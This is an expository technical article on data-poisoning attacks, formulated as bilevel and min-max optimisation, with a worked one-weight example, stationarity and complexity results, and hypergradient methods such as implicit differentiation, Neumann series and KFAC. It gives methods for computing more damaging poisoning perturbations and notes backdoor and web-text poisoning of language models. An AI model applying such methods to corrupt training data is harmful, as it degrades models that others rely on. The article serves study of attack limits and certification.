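# Bilevel and minimax formulations of training-time attacks: why gradient-based attackers reach only stationary points

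## The attack, the learner and the perturbation

A training-time attack, also known as data poisoning, changes the data or signals from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the finished model serves the attacker's aim. By contrast, an attacker who targets a finished model looks for inputs that it gets wrong. Anyone who gathers training data from the web, users or outside suppliers runs some risk of poisoning, since nobody can check every item. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) mentions PDFRate, an online malware detector that lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts. A user who repeatedly submitted false corrections could gradually degrade the model.

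*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of attack by their goal. Indiscriminate attacks raise the model's error on ordinary inputs, targeted attacks cause errors on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks train the model to misread any input carrying a chosen pattern. Some attacks need little mathematics, such as flipping labels or pasting a fixed pattern into images, which are among the six families of method listed in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Other attackers search for the most damaging change by optimisation, usually by following a gradient uphill. This search generally reaches only a stationary point, roughly a place where no small change helps the attacker, so a far more damaging attack may exist elsewhere.

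### The bilevel problem

A model's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, written w. The training loss, ℓ(w, δ), measures how badly a model with weights w fits its training data. Here δ is the perturbation, the part of the data that the attacker controls. A typical learner runs gradient descent: it finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats. As a formula, each step is

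w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w, δ),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and the learning rate η sets the length of the step.

The attacker picks δ from an allowed set Δ, the attacker's budget, before training starts and cannot intervene afterwards. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2025) lets the attacker rewrite 1,000 of 40,000 training images, as long as every pixel keeps a valid brightness. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) lets the attacker change every training point but caps the total change.

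The attacker's objective, U(w), scores the trained weights from the attacker's side. For an indiscriminate attack, U is usually the loss on clean data. An attacker who wants a particular mistake can relabel clean examples with the desired wrong answers and take U to be minus the loss on those. Putting the two parties together gives

maximise U(w\*) over δ in Δ, where w\* minimises ℓ(w, δ) over w.

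This is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem in which one variable must itself solve another optimisation problem. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe the same structure as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader (here the attacker) moves first and a follower (the learner) makes its best reply. δ does not appear in U and affects it only through the weights that the learner reaches, so an attacker who holds w fixed and differentiates U with respect to δ gets zero. To get a useful gradient, the attacker has to work out how the trained weights would change if the data changed.

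All of this assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the loss and the training algorithm. Cinà and colleagues call this the white-box setting and defend it as a worst-case analysis, though they acknowledge that it does not always match practice. An attacker who knows less can train a surrogate model and use it to compute the attack. Any mathematical guarantee then applies to the surrogate and may not hold for the victim.

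### One weight and two data points

A very small example is enough to show most of the difficulties. The model has a single weight and predicts w times the feature it receives. The training set holds a clean point with feature 1 and label 1, and a poisoned point with feature δ and label 1. The attacker may set δ anywhere in [−3, 3] but cannot touch the label. The learner minimises

ℓ(w, δ) = ½(w − 1)² + ½(wδ − 1)²,

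and the attacker maximises the clean loss, U(w) = ½(w − 1)². Without the poisoned point the learner would settle on w = 1 and make no error.

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each variable, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. With one weight it is just the ordinary derivative:

∂ℓ/∂w = (w − 1) + δ(wδ − 1) = (1 + δ²)w − (1 + δ).

Setting this to zero gives the learner's answer to any perturbation:

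w\*(δ) = (1 + δ)/(1 + δ²).

If δ = 1, the poisoned point is a copy of the clean one, so w\* stays at 1 and the attack has no effect. If δ = −1, the clean point pulls the weight towards 1 and the poisoned point pulls it towards −1, so the learner settles on w\* = 0, with a clean loss of ½.

A point with zero gradient could also be a maximum or a flat spot, but here it is a minimum because the second derivative of ℓ in w is 1 + δ², which is always positive. With many weights, the second derivatives form a square table, the Hessian, which records the curvature in every direction. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. For a smooth function, this means that the curvature is nowhere negative, and every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that earlier attacks on convex learners relied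 on this property to replace the condition that the learner has found its minimum with the equation "the gradient is zero", which is much easier to handle.

Strong convexity also requires the curvature to be at least some fixed positive amount in every direction, which makes the minimiser unique. In the example that amount is 1. Practical learners can have this property too. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) study logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no labels, with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector added to the loss. They prove that the curvature is then at least 2λ, wherever the attacker puts the poisoned points.

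Smoothness limits curvature from above. A function f has smoothness constant L if its gradient never changes faster than L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(z) − ∇f(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖.

Engstrom and colleagues recall that optimisers care about L because a gradient descent step of size 1/L is certain to lower f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). Without such a bound, a step in the right direction can overshoot badly. In the example, the training loss as a function of w has L = 1 + δ², and L is at most 10 on the allowed set. A learner with learning rate 0.1 therefore makes progress whichever allowed δ the attacker chooses.

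These are properties of the learner's problem in w, and they do not make the attacker's problem in δ as well behaved. Even here, the clean loss as a function of δ has several local maxima with different values.

The attacker also has to keep δ within the budget. Projection does this by replacing a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. If the largest allowed value is 3, a step that would take δ to 3.4 ends at 3. For images, Engstrom and colleagues project pixel by pixel, clipping each value to the range from 0 to 1.

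### Three models of the learner

The phrase "w\* minimises ℓ" describes an ideal learner. Authors model the learner in different ways, and each model gives the attacker a different function of δ to maximise.

If the learner reaches its exact minimum, the attacker's function is the hyper-objective, F(δ) = U(w\*(δ)). A guarantee about F therefore concerns the damage to a victim who fully minimises the training loss. If several weight settings tie for the minimum, F is ambiguous, because U may differ between them. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, let the attacker choose among the tied minimisers, which is called the optimistic convention in bilevel optimisation. A real learner may reach a different minimiser from the one the attacker would choose.

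Neural network training seldom reaches an exact minimum, so Muñoz-González and colleagues replace the minimiser with the weights w_T(δ) that the learner has after T gradient steps. The attacker then runs gradient ascent on the T-step objective, F_T(δ) = U(w_T(δ)). Their experiments used 200 steps against a small neural network and 100 against logistic regression. A guarantee about F_T concerns the damage to a victim who runs the same T steps from the same starting weights.

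F and F_T can differ greatly. If the learner in the example starts at w = 0 and takes one step with learning rate 0.1, it reaches w = 0.1(1 + δ). For the harmless perturbation δ = 1 this is 0.2, so F_1(1) = 0.32 while F(1) = 0. The 0.32 is due entirely to unfinished training, not to the poison. More steps shrink the difference here because the training loss is strongly convex and the steps are short enough.

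In the zero-sum (min-max) form, the attacker maximises the same loss that the learner minimises. The attacker's objective is the value function V(δ), the lowest training loss that the learner can reach under δ. A guarantee about V therefore concerns how badly the learner must fit the poisoned training set. This form is attractive because δ appears directly in the attacker's objective, so the attacker can optimise it without tracing how δ changes w\*. Lu and colleagues object that this objective need not reflect the harm on test data, and the example supports their objection. At δ = 0 the model predicts 0 for the poisoned point whatever w is, so the training loss cannot fall below ½. The learner still finds w\* = 1 and makes no error on the clean point.

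The zero-sum form seems more useful to defenders. Squared errors are never negative, so in the example the full training loss at w\* is at least as large as its clean part, and any upper bound on V is also an upper bound on F. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) uses a min-max loss of this kind and computes both an upper bound on it and a candidate attack.

### From one poisoned point to current work

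The earliest poisoning attacks did not optimise the features of the data. Cinà and colleagues credit Biggio and co-workers with the label-flip attack, which mislabels some training examples without changing their features. Researchers later found that random flips can be far less effective than the best ones, and that finding the best ones is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

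*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced the gradient to these attacks. A support vector machine separates two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as the data allow. The attacker adds one training point with a fixed label and moves its features to raise the loss on a separate validation set. The point starts as a copy of a real example with its label flipped. At each step, the method retrains the classifier, uses the classifier's optimality conditions to compute how the solution would respond to a tiny movement of the point, and moves the point slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It stops when the gain falls below a threshold. In example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, one such point raised the error from between 2 and 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent, though results varied considerably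 over repeated runs. The label flip accounts only for the error at the starting point, so moving the point caused much of the increase.

Biggio and colleagues knew that their objective was not convex, and reported that gradient ascent "reliably identifies good local maxima". Their direct evidence came from an artificial problem with two features, where they could compute the loss for attack points across a whole square and see where the ascent had ended. With a linear classifier the loss had no upper limit, so they confined the attack point to a box, and the ascent stopped in a corner of it. The digit images have 784 features, too many to map the loss surface exhaustively, so the digit experiment shows that the attack did harm but not how much more harm another point could have done.

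Mei and Zhu turned the idea into a general framework. Their attacker minimises the sum of a risk, which measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and an effort, which measures how much the data changed. They noted that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general and restricted the framework to convex learners and to data that can vary continuously. In each round, the attacker takes a projected gradient step on the data and then retrains the model.

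In one demonstration, Mei and Zhu used a century of records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year. The fictitious attacker wanted to hide the downward trend. For linear regression the problem has an exact solution, and when effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the attack that takes the least effort alters a single year. Mei and Zhu called their attacks optimal, which is true in some of their settings. For the support vector machine, they had a proof that the attacker's problem was convex. For logistic regression, Moreira Costa and colleagues point out that Mei and Zhu did not certify that the attack they found was the global optimum.

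Engstrom and colleagues extend the T-step view to an entire training run and differentiate through all of it. Their 1,000 altered images cut a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, from 92 to 78 percent. The strongest earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same limits on pixel values. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) use poisoning as a test problem for general bilevel algorithms. In this setting, a hypergradient is the gradient of F with respect to δ. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) applies the bilevel formulation to reinforcement learning, where the attacker tampers with the experience from which a policy learns so that the policy receives less reward in the real environment.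 Much of the poisoning that Zhao and colleagues describe for language models is cruder and does not involve solving a bilevel problem. For example, an attacker may plant false text where web crawlers will collect it.

Moreira Costa and colleagues again use the exact learner and the objective from the one-weight example, the loss on clean training data. Attacks found by local optimisation made the classifier worse on most of the eight data sets, but it remained hard to prove that any such attack was the worst possible. The researchers report similar trouble in 2025 work by Guedes-Ayala and co-workers on ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights, where only toy examples could be solved to global optimality.

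## What a first-order stationary point is and why gradient ascent stops there

Gradient ascent raises the attacker's objective step by step until it stalls. In the one-weight example it is possible to list every point where it can stall. Putting w\*(δ) into the clean loss gives the hyper-objective

F(δ) = ½ [δ(1 − δ)/(1 + δ²)]²,

whose derivative is

F′(δ) = δ(1 − δ)(1 − 2δ − δ²)/(1 + δ²)³.

The derivative is zero at δ = 0, δ = 1 and the two roots of 1 − 2δ − δ², which are −1 + √2 ≈ 0.414 and −1 − √2 ≈ −2.414. The right end of the budget, δ = 3, is also a stationary point, because F is still rising there, with slope 0.084, but the attacker may not go any further. The left end, δ = −3, is not a stationary point, because F rises from there into the interval.

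| Stationary point δ | Clean loss F(δ) | Kind | Starting points that lead there |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.414 | 0.729 | global maximum | from −3 up to, but not including, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | minimum | only 0 itself |
| 0.414 | 0.021 | local maximum | between 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0 | minimum | only 1 itself |
| 3 | 0.180 | local maximum on the boundary | above 1 |

The last column follows from the sign of F′, provided the steps are short enough not to jump over a stationary point. The second derivative of F peaks at about 1.7 on the allowed set, so F has smoothness constant L = 2. The training loss has a separate smoothness constant in w, which reaches 10. With steps of ½F′(δ), the new position is a nondecreasing function of the old one, so the ascent cannot cross from one row of the table into another.

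The global maximum does about 34 times as much damage as the local one at δ = 0.414, but an attacker who starts between 0 and 1 will never reach it. Starting from real data can be even worse, because an attacker who copies the clean point starts at δ = 1, where the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. A small nudge to the left leads to a loss of 0.021 and one to the right leads to 0.18, but neither leads to the worst attack, which lies on the other side of 0.

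### Two measures of "nearly stationary"

Numerical methods rarely land exactly on a stationary point, so guarantees include a tolerance ε. Without a budget, a point δ is ε-first-order stationary for an objective f when ‖∇f(δ)‖ ≤ ε. A short move of length t in any direction then raises f by at most about εt. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) use this definition in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* and warn that, for an arbitrary smooth function, the condition is "certainly insufficient for any type of optimality". In the example, δ = 0.005 has slope 0.0049, so it counts as a stationary attack at ε = 0.01, although it does almost nothing, with a clean loss of roughly 0.00001.

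With a budget, the size of the gradient is the wrong test for stationarity, because a constrained optimum need not have zero gradient (*Broximal Gradient Descent*, 2026). The point δ = 3 is an example. Optimisers use two main tests instead.

The gradient mapping measures how far a projected step actually moves. Write P for projection onto the allowed set. Then

G(δ) = L [P(δ + ∇f(δ)/L) − δ],

and δ is ε-stationary if ‖G(δ)‖ ≤ ε. If the step stays inside the budget, G is simply the gradient. If the budget cuts the step short, G shrinks accordingly, and at δ = 3 it is zero. *Convex Optimization* (2014) introduces it for this reason: a shortened step cannot make the progress that the full gradient would suggest.

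The best linear improvement pretends that f is a straight slope and looks for the largest gain anywhere in the allowed set Δ:

g(δ) = the maximum of ⟨∇f(δ), s − δ⟩ over all s in Δ.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. A point δ is ε-stationary if g(δ) ≤ ε. The quantity g(δ) is also called the Frank-Wolfe gap, after an algorithm that computes it at every step.

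On a convex allowed set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, G and g are zero at exactly the same points. At a positive tolerance they disagree, because G is a slope and g is a gain, meaning a slope times a distance. With a single variable the difference is easy to see. Let a be the size of the slope and d the distance to the end of the budget in the uphill direction. The gradient mapping has size min(a, Ld), while the best linear improvement is a·d. In the example, with L = 2 and ε = 0.01:

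- At δ = 0.392, the slope is 0.0097 and the budget ends 2.608 away. The gradient mapping is 0.0097, which passes. The best linear improvement is 0.025, which fails.
- At δ = 2.99, the slope is 0.084 and the budget ends 0.01 away. The gradient mapping is 0.02, which fails. The best linear improvement is 0.0008, which passes.

Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018), in *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, derive the general conversion. If D is the diameter of the allowed set and B bounds the size of the gradient, then

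‖G‖² ≤ L·g  and  g ≤ (D + B/L)‖G‖.

(Their lemma omits the factor L in the first inequality, but their proof contains it.) Because of the square, a best linear improvement of 0.01 guarantees only a gradient mapping of at most 0.1 when L = 1. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, find the same weaker guarantee in a game where each of two players controls one number. There, a bound of ε in the linear sense gives a bound of √(2ε) in the projected-step sense.

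The choice of measure can make one algorithm look much faster than another. Balasubramanian and Ghadimi study methods that see only noisy function values, as an attacker without gradients might. One method needs on the order of d/ε⁴ evaluations in d dimensions and another only d/ε², but the second figure is for the squared gradient mapping. They note that under the best linear improvement, both methods need the same order of evaluations.

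### The guarantee for projected ascent

Suppose that f has smoothness constant L, that it is bounded above on the allowed set, and that the allowed set is convex. Intervals, pixel ranges and caps on the total change all satisfy the last condition. The attacker repeats the step

δ⁺ = P(δ + ∇f(δ)/L).

By the definition of the gradient mapping G, each step moves δ by G/L. Each step also increases the objective by at least ‖G‖²/(2L). *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) gives a short proof for descent, which carries over to ascent with the signs reversed.

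First, smoothness limits how far f can fall below its own linear prediction:

f(δ⁺) ≥ f(δ) + ⟨∇f(δ), δ⁺ − δ⟩ − (L/2)‖δ⁺ − δ‖².

Substituting δ⁺ − δ = G/L gives

f(δ⁺) − f(δ) ≥ ⟨∇f(δ), G⟩/L − ‖G‖²/(2L).

It remains to show that the inner product is at least ‖G‖². When P sends a point v to its nearest allowed point p, the direction from p to v makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from p to any other allowed point z. In symbols, ⟨v − p, z − p⟩ ≤ 0. Taking v = δ + ∇f(δ)/L, p = δ⁺ and z = δ turns this into

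⟨∇f(δ) − G, −G⟩ ≤ 0,

which rearranges to ⟨∇f(δ), G⟩ ≥ ‖G‖². The gain is therefore at least ‖G‖²/L − ‖G‖²/(2L) = ‖G‖²/(2L).

Let h be the most f can rise above its starting value. If the gradient mapping stayed above ε for T steps, f would rise by more than Tε²/(2L). It cannot rise by more than h, so T must be less than 2Lh/ε². Some iterate among the first 2Lh/ε² (rounded up) is therefore ε-stationary. With L = 10, h = 1 and ε = 0.01, that bound is 200,000 steps, and halving ε quadruples it.

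*Data-driven discovery of sparse governing equations with parameterized operators* (2026) gives a lemma that covers any step size η below 2/L, not only 1/L. Each step raises the objective by at least (1/η − L/2) times the squared distance moved. The same lemma shows that every local optimum is a fixed point of the projected step, whatever the step size, so an attacker who reaches one stays there.

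The guarantee covers some iterate, not necessarily the last. This matters little to the attacker, because f never decreases from one iterate to the next, so the last iterate does at least as much damage as any earlier one. But anyone who wants to certify that the final attack is stationary has to compute G at the last iterate.

The worst-case count can also be far higher than the number of steps needed. Starting from δ = 0.1 in the example, the formula with L = 2 allows for about 29,000 steps before the slope falls below 0.01, but the actual ascent takes 12. It is then at δ = 0.392, with a clean loss of 0.021, and is heading to the poor local maximum, so fast convergence is not evidence of a strong attack.

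Ostrovskii, Lowy and Razaviyayn (2020), in *Efficient Search of First-Order Nash Equilibria in Nonconvex-Concave Smooth Min-Max Problems*, prefer a stricter measure than the gradient mapping. They take the largest gain that smoothness guarantees from a single move, multiply it by 2L and take the square root. The result is never smaller than ‖G‖, and they give an example where ‖G‖ is at most ε while the stricter measure is arbitrarily large. For a single objective, the count of 2Lh/ε² steps also holds for the stricter measure, because the projected step is the move that achieves this guaranteed gain.

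*Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* (Lacoste-Julien, 2016) proves a similar guarantee on the best linear improvement for the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. This algorithm replaces the projection with a move towards the point s that achieves the maximum in the best linear improvement. When h is at most LD²/2, about 2LhD²/ε² steps are enough. The dependence on ε is the same, but the additional factor of D² makes the count 36 times as large in the example, where D = 6.

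Lacoste-Julien also points out a case in which this measure does limit how much more damage the attacker could have done. If f is concave on a convex region around δ, meaning that it never curves upward there, no point in that region beats δ by more than g(δ). Near 0.414 this rules out a much better attack close by, but the limit does not extend to −2.414, because F curves upward in between.

All of this assumes the attacker has the exact gradient of a smooth function. Whether F or F_T is smooth depends on the learner.

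### Could a better algorithm do more?

For functions known only to have a Lipschitz gradient (a finite L), gradient ascent is as good as possible up to a constant factor. Carmon and colleagues prove that any algorithm, even a randomised one that sees all derivatives at each point it queries, needs on the order of Lh/ε² queries on some such function. If the Hessian also changes at a bounded rate, a version of Newton's method reduces the dependence on ε to ε^(−3/2), though each step may require a lot of computation in high dimension. Methods that use only gradients benefit less. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (2017), by the same team, shows that deterministic gradient methods cannot do better than ε^(−12/7) under that extra assumption, or ε^(−8/5) even on arbitrarily smooth functions.

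These bounds use functions whose dimension grows as ε shrinks. In two dimensions the problem is easier, but *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (2023) proves that the best deterministic method still needs on the order of 1/ε queries. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (2025) shows that making queries in parallel does not remove the dependence on ε either. In a fixed dimension d, an algorithm that uses only about log(1/ε) successive rounds needs roughly ε^(−(d−1)/2) queries per round.

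Much the same is true with constraints. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) recall that on the order of 1/ε² queries are enough to find an approximate stationary point, and that some polynomial dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable. They contrast this with general min-max problems, where finding a joint stationary pair can take exponentially many queries.

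In general, finding the global optimum can take an infeasible number of queries. Carmon and colleagues cite a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to come within ε of the optimal value of a function of d variables with a Lipschitz gradient grows at least like (1/ε)^d. For the 784 features of Biggio and colleagues' digit images and ε = 0.1, this is 10^784. Smoothness alone does not rule out this worst case, but a particular poisoning problem may have other structure that makes it far easier, as some of Mei and Zhu's did.

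### Saddle points

A saddle point is stationary but is neither a maximum nor a minimum: the function rises in some directions and falls in others. The one-weight example acquires saddles when the attacker gets a second poisoned point, also with label 1 and a feature between −3 and 3. The learner's answer becomes

w\* = (1 + δ₁ + δ₂)/(1 + δ₁² + δ₂²).

At δ₁ ≈ 1.10, δ₂ = 3, the clean loss is 0.149. Increasing δ₂ would raise the loss, but δ₂ is already at its limit, and the slope in δ₁ is zero. Both first-order measures are therefore zero. Yet this point is a minimum along the edge δ₂ = 3, so moving δ₁ in either direction raises the loss. If δ₁ increases, ascent ends at the corner (3, 3) with a loss of 0.199. If δ₁ decreases, ascent with short steps follows the edge at first, then leaves it and reaches the global maximum at δ₁ = δ₂ ≈ −1.37, with a loss of 0.933.

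Second-order methods use curvature to rule out such points. For an attacker without constraints, an ε-second-order stationary point has a gradient of norm at most ε and no direction in which f curves upward by more than √(ρε), where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) shows that plain gradient descent from a random start, if it converges, almost surely converges to a second-order stationary point, but it may take exponentially long to escape the saddles it passes. Adding small random perturbations reduces this to polynomial time. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) explains that perturbations work because the points from which descent gets stuck form a thin band around the saddle, and a random perturbation is very unlikely to land in it. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) shows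 that the perturbed method needs about ε^(−2) steps, the same as for first-order points apart from logarithmic factors.

Budgets complicate this. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos, 2026) uses two established definitions of a second-order stationary point. The weaker one checks curvature only along directions that keep every active limit active, which at the saddle above means changing δ₁ alone. The curvature in that direction is about 0.044, so the definition rejects the point if the tolerance is below that. The stronger definition also considers moves back into the allowed set. Checking whether a point satisfies it is coNP-hard when the dimension can grow, so there is probably no efficient general test.

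Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that finding a second-order point is PLS-complete under the weaker definition, and also under the stronger definition in any fixed dimension of at least two. PLS is a class of problems in which each step towards a solution is easy to compute but the number of steps may be exponential. Finding a first-order point under linear constraints is complete for CLS, a smaller class that corresponds to continuous improvement rules. The second-order problem remains PLS-hard on the unit square even when every approximate first-order point lies well away from the edges, so the difficulty comes from avoiding saddles rather than from handling the boundary.

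Therefore, unless PLS and CLS coincide, no efficient method with a continuous update rule can guarantee that it stops only at second-order points. The minimum at δ = 0 in the one-weight example gives some intuition. An ascent rule has to move left from points just below 0 and right from points just above, so a continuous rule has to stay put at 0.

The hardness result limits attackers less than it seems to, because it concerns reaching very high accuracy in a running time that grows only with the number of digits in ε. For moderate accuracy, Kontogiannis and colleagues point to an existing algorithm, SNAP, that reaches the weaker kind of second-order point in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. The bigger limitation is that second-order methods rule out saddles and minima as stopping points but not poor local maxima, such as the point 0.414, which passes every second-order test.

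### What random restarts can show

The usual remedy for poor local maxima is to run the ascent from many random starting points and keep the best result. In the one-weight example, a start chosen uniformly from [−3, 3] leads to the global maximum half the time, to δ = 3 a third of the time and to δ = 0.414 a sixth of the time. The probability that ten independent starts all miss the global maximum is therefore about one in a thousand.

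In larger problems, a random start can be much less likely to reach the global maximum. Suppose an attacker faces 20 separate copies of the example and wants to maximise the total loss. A random start leads to the global maximum only if all 20 values begin below 0, which has a probability of about one in a million. An attacker who knows that the copies are separate could solve them one by one, but gradient ascent does not use this fact. In a real attack on F, each step also requires training a new model, so even a thousand restarts may take too much computation.

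If 300 independent restarts find nothing better than the best attack so far, the attacker can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of starts drawn in the same way would lead to a better one. This does not limit how much better those rare attacks could be. The result is also of little use if every start is a small variation on the clean data. In the one-weight example, starts close to δ = 1 never reach the global maximum.

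The damage caused by the best attack from any number of restarts is a lower bound on the worst possible damage. An upper bound requires a different method, such as the exact verification in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), which covers every allowed perturbation at once.

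## The attacker's gradient when the learner is trained to its minimum

To run gradient ascent on the hyper-objective F, the attacker needs the gradient of F, called the hypergradient. In the one-weight example, ordinary calculus was enough to find it because w\*(δ) has a formula. Most models have no such formula, but their trained weights satisfy an equation that the attacker can differentiate.

### Differentiating the optimality condition

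At the minimum of the training loss, the gradient in w is zero, and this holds for every δ:

∇ℓ(w\*(δ), δ) = 0.

If δ moves a little, the left side changes directly, because the data have changed, and indirectly, because w\* has moved. The two changes must cancel. Write H for the Hessian of ℓ in w, and J for the table of mixed second derivatives, which records how the training gradient changes as each coordinate of δ changes. Then

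H · dw\*/dδ + J = 0, so dw\*/dδ = −H⁻¹J.

The chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

∇F(δ) = −Jᵀ H⁻¹ ∇U(w\*).

Here ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The derivation uses the implicit function theorem and needs H to be invertible, which strong convexity guarantees. The inverse appears because the less the training loss curves, the further a small change in the data moves the weights.

In the example at δ = 0.5, the learner's minimum is w\* = 1.2. The Hessian is 1 + δ² = 1.25 and the mixed derivative is 2δw\* − 1 = 0.2, so dw\*/dδ = −0.2/1.25 = −0.16. The slope of the clean loss is w\* − 1 = 0.2, so the hypergradient is 0.2 × (−0.16) = −0.032. Direct differentiation of F gives the same value. An attacker following this gradient therefore lowers δ toward the poor local maximum at δ = 0.414.

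With many weights, the order of the multiplications matters. The attacker could first compute H⁻¹J, which takes one linear system for every coordinate of δ. Ehrhardt and Roberts (2023), in *Analyzing Inexact Hypergradients for Bilevel Learning*, recommend solving the single system

Hv = ∇U(w\*)

and then computing −Jᵀv. For an attacker who alters 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, as Engstrom and colleagues did, this replaces about three million linear systems with one.

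### Solving the linear system

Even one system is hard to solve directly because the Hessian H is so large. For BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, H has about 10¹⁶ entries. But iterative solvers only require products of H with vectors, and automatic differentiation can compute each product in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without storing H.

Conjugate gradient starts from a trial v and improves it by minimising ½vᵀHv − vᵀ∇U, which is smallest when Hv = ∇U. Each iteration takes one Hessian-vector product. The main source of error is stopping early. The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grows with the square root of the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. If H has directions of negative curvature, as it can in a half-trained neural network, the method is no longer guaranteed to converge.

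The Neumann series replaces the inverse with a sum:

H⁻¹ = η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …],

where I is the identity matrix and η is a step size. Each further term costs one Hessian-vector product, and the error comes from the terms left out. The series converges only if η is less than 2 divided by the largest curvature. In the example, η = 0.1 is safe for every allowed δ. At δ = 0.5, however, the terms then shrink by only an eighth each time, and the first ten recover just 74 percent of the inverse. With η = 1, three terms come within 2 percent, but the same choice makes the series diverge at δ = 3, where the curvature is 10.

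Some methods keep only the first term, which amounts to treating H as the identity. They need no Hessian-vector products but leave out curvature. With one weight, this approximation only rescales the hypergradient (to −0.04 at δ = 0.5 if η = 1), but with many weights it can change the hypergradient's direction, because it understates the response of the weights that move most easily.

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* instead approximates the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) was already a standard tool for speeding up neural network training, and it handles each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. KFAC approximates this part using two matrices, A and B, with a million entries each. Each entry of A is the average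 product of two of the layer's inputs, and each entry of B is the average product of the gradients at two of its outputs. To apply the approximate inverse, the attacker arranges the layer's part of ∇U as a matrix M and computes B⁻¹MA⁻¹. This requires inverting two moderately sized matrices per layer and some multiplications, with no iterations.

KFAC ignores curvature that links different layers and treats a layer's inputs as unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. It also replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature. More computation does not remove these errors, whereas further iterations bring conjugate gradient closer to the exact answer. Users of KFAC also add a small positive amount, called damping, to the diagonals of A and B, because the curvature of neural networks is often singular. Damping makes the inversion stable but understates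 how far the weights move in nearly flat directions.

The KFAC researchers compared these approximations with the exact inverse on linear regression with 100 random data points. As the number of weights increased from 10 to 500, the relative error rose from 0.06 to 7.8 percent for ten conjugate gradient iterations and from 0.01 to 14 percent for a 50-term Neumann series. KFAC's error stayed at 0.76 percent. The test favors KFAC, though, because KFAC equals the Hessian, apart from sampling noise, for a linear model with squared loss. The results are therefore weaker evidence that KFAC is accurate for deep networks than that iterative solvers with a fixed number of iterations become less accurate on badly conditioned problems.

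### Using first derivatives only

Penalty methods avoid second derivatives altogether. Imagine a learner who gives the attacker's objective a small weight ν and minimises ℓ(w, δ) − νU(w). Let w_ν be the result. For small ν, it differs from w\* by approximately νH⁻¹∇U, so training the second model does the work of the linear solve. Comparing how the training loss depends on δ at the two sets of weights gives

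∇F(δ) ≈ [∂ℓ(w\*, δ)/∂δ − ∂ℓ(w_ν, δ)/∂δ] / ν,

where each derivative holds w fixed. The cost is two training problems and some ordinary gradients.

The name comes from another way of writing the same problem, in which the attacker chooses both δ and w to maximise U(w) minus a penalty of 1/ν for every unit by which ℓ(w, δ) exceeds the lowest loss the learner can reach. BOME and F²SA belong to this family. In *Faster Gradient Methods for Highly-Smooth Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that F²SA's gradient estimate is a forward difference, the simplest numerical approximation to a derivative, and that its error is proportional to ν. They reduce the error by training one model with weight ν and the other with weight −ν, so that the leading errors cancel. This still takes only two training problems.

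In the example at δ = 0.5, the true hypergradient is −0.0320. The forward difference gives −0.0363 with ν = 0.1 and −0.0324 with ν = 0.01. The two-sided difference already gives −0.0324 with ν = 0.1.

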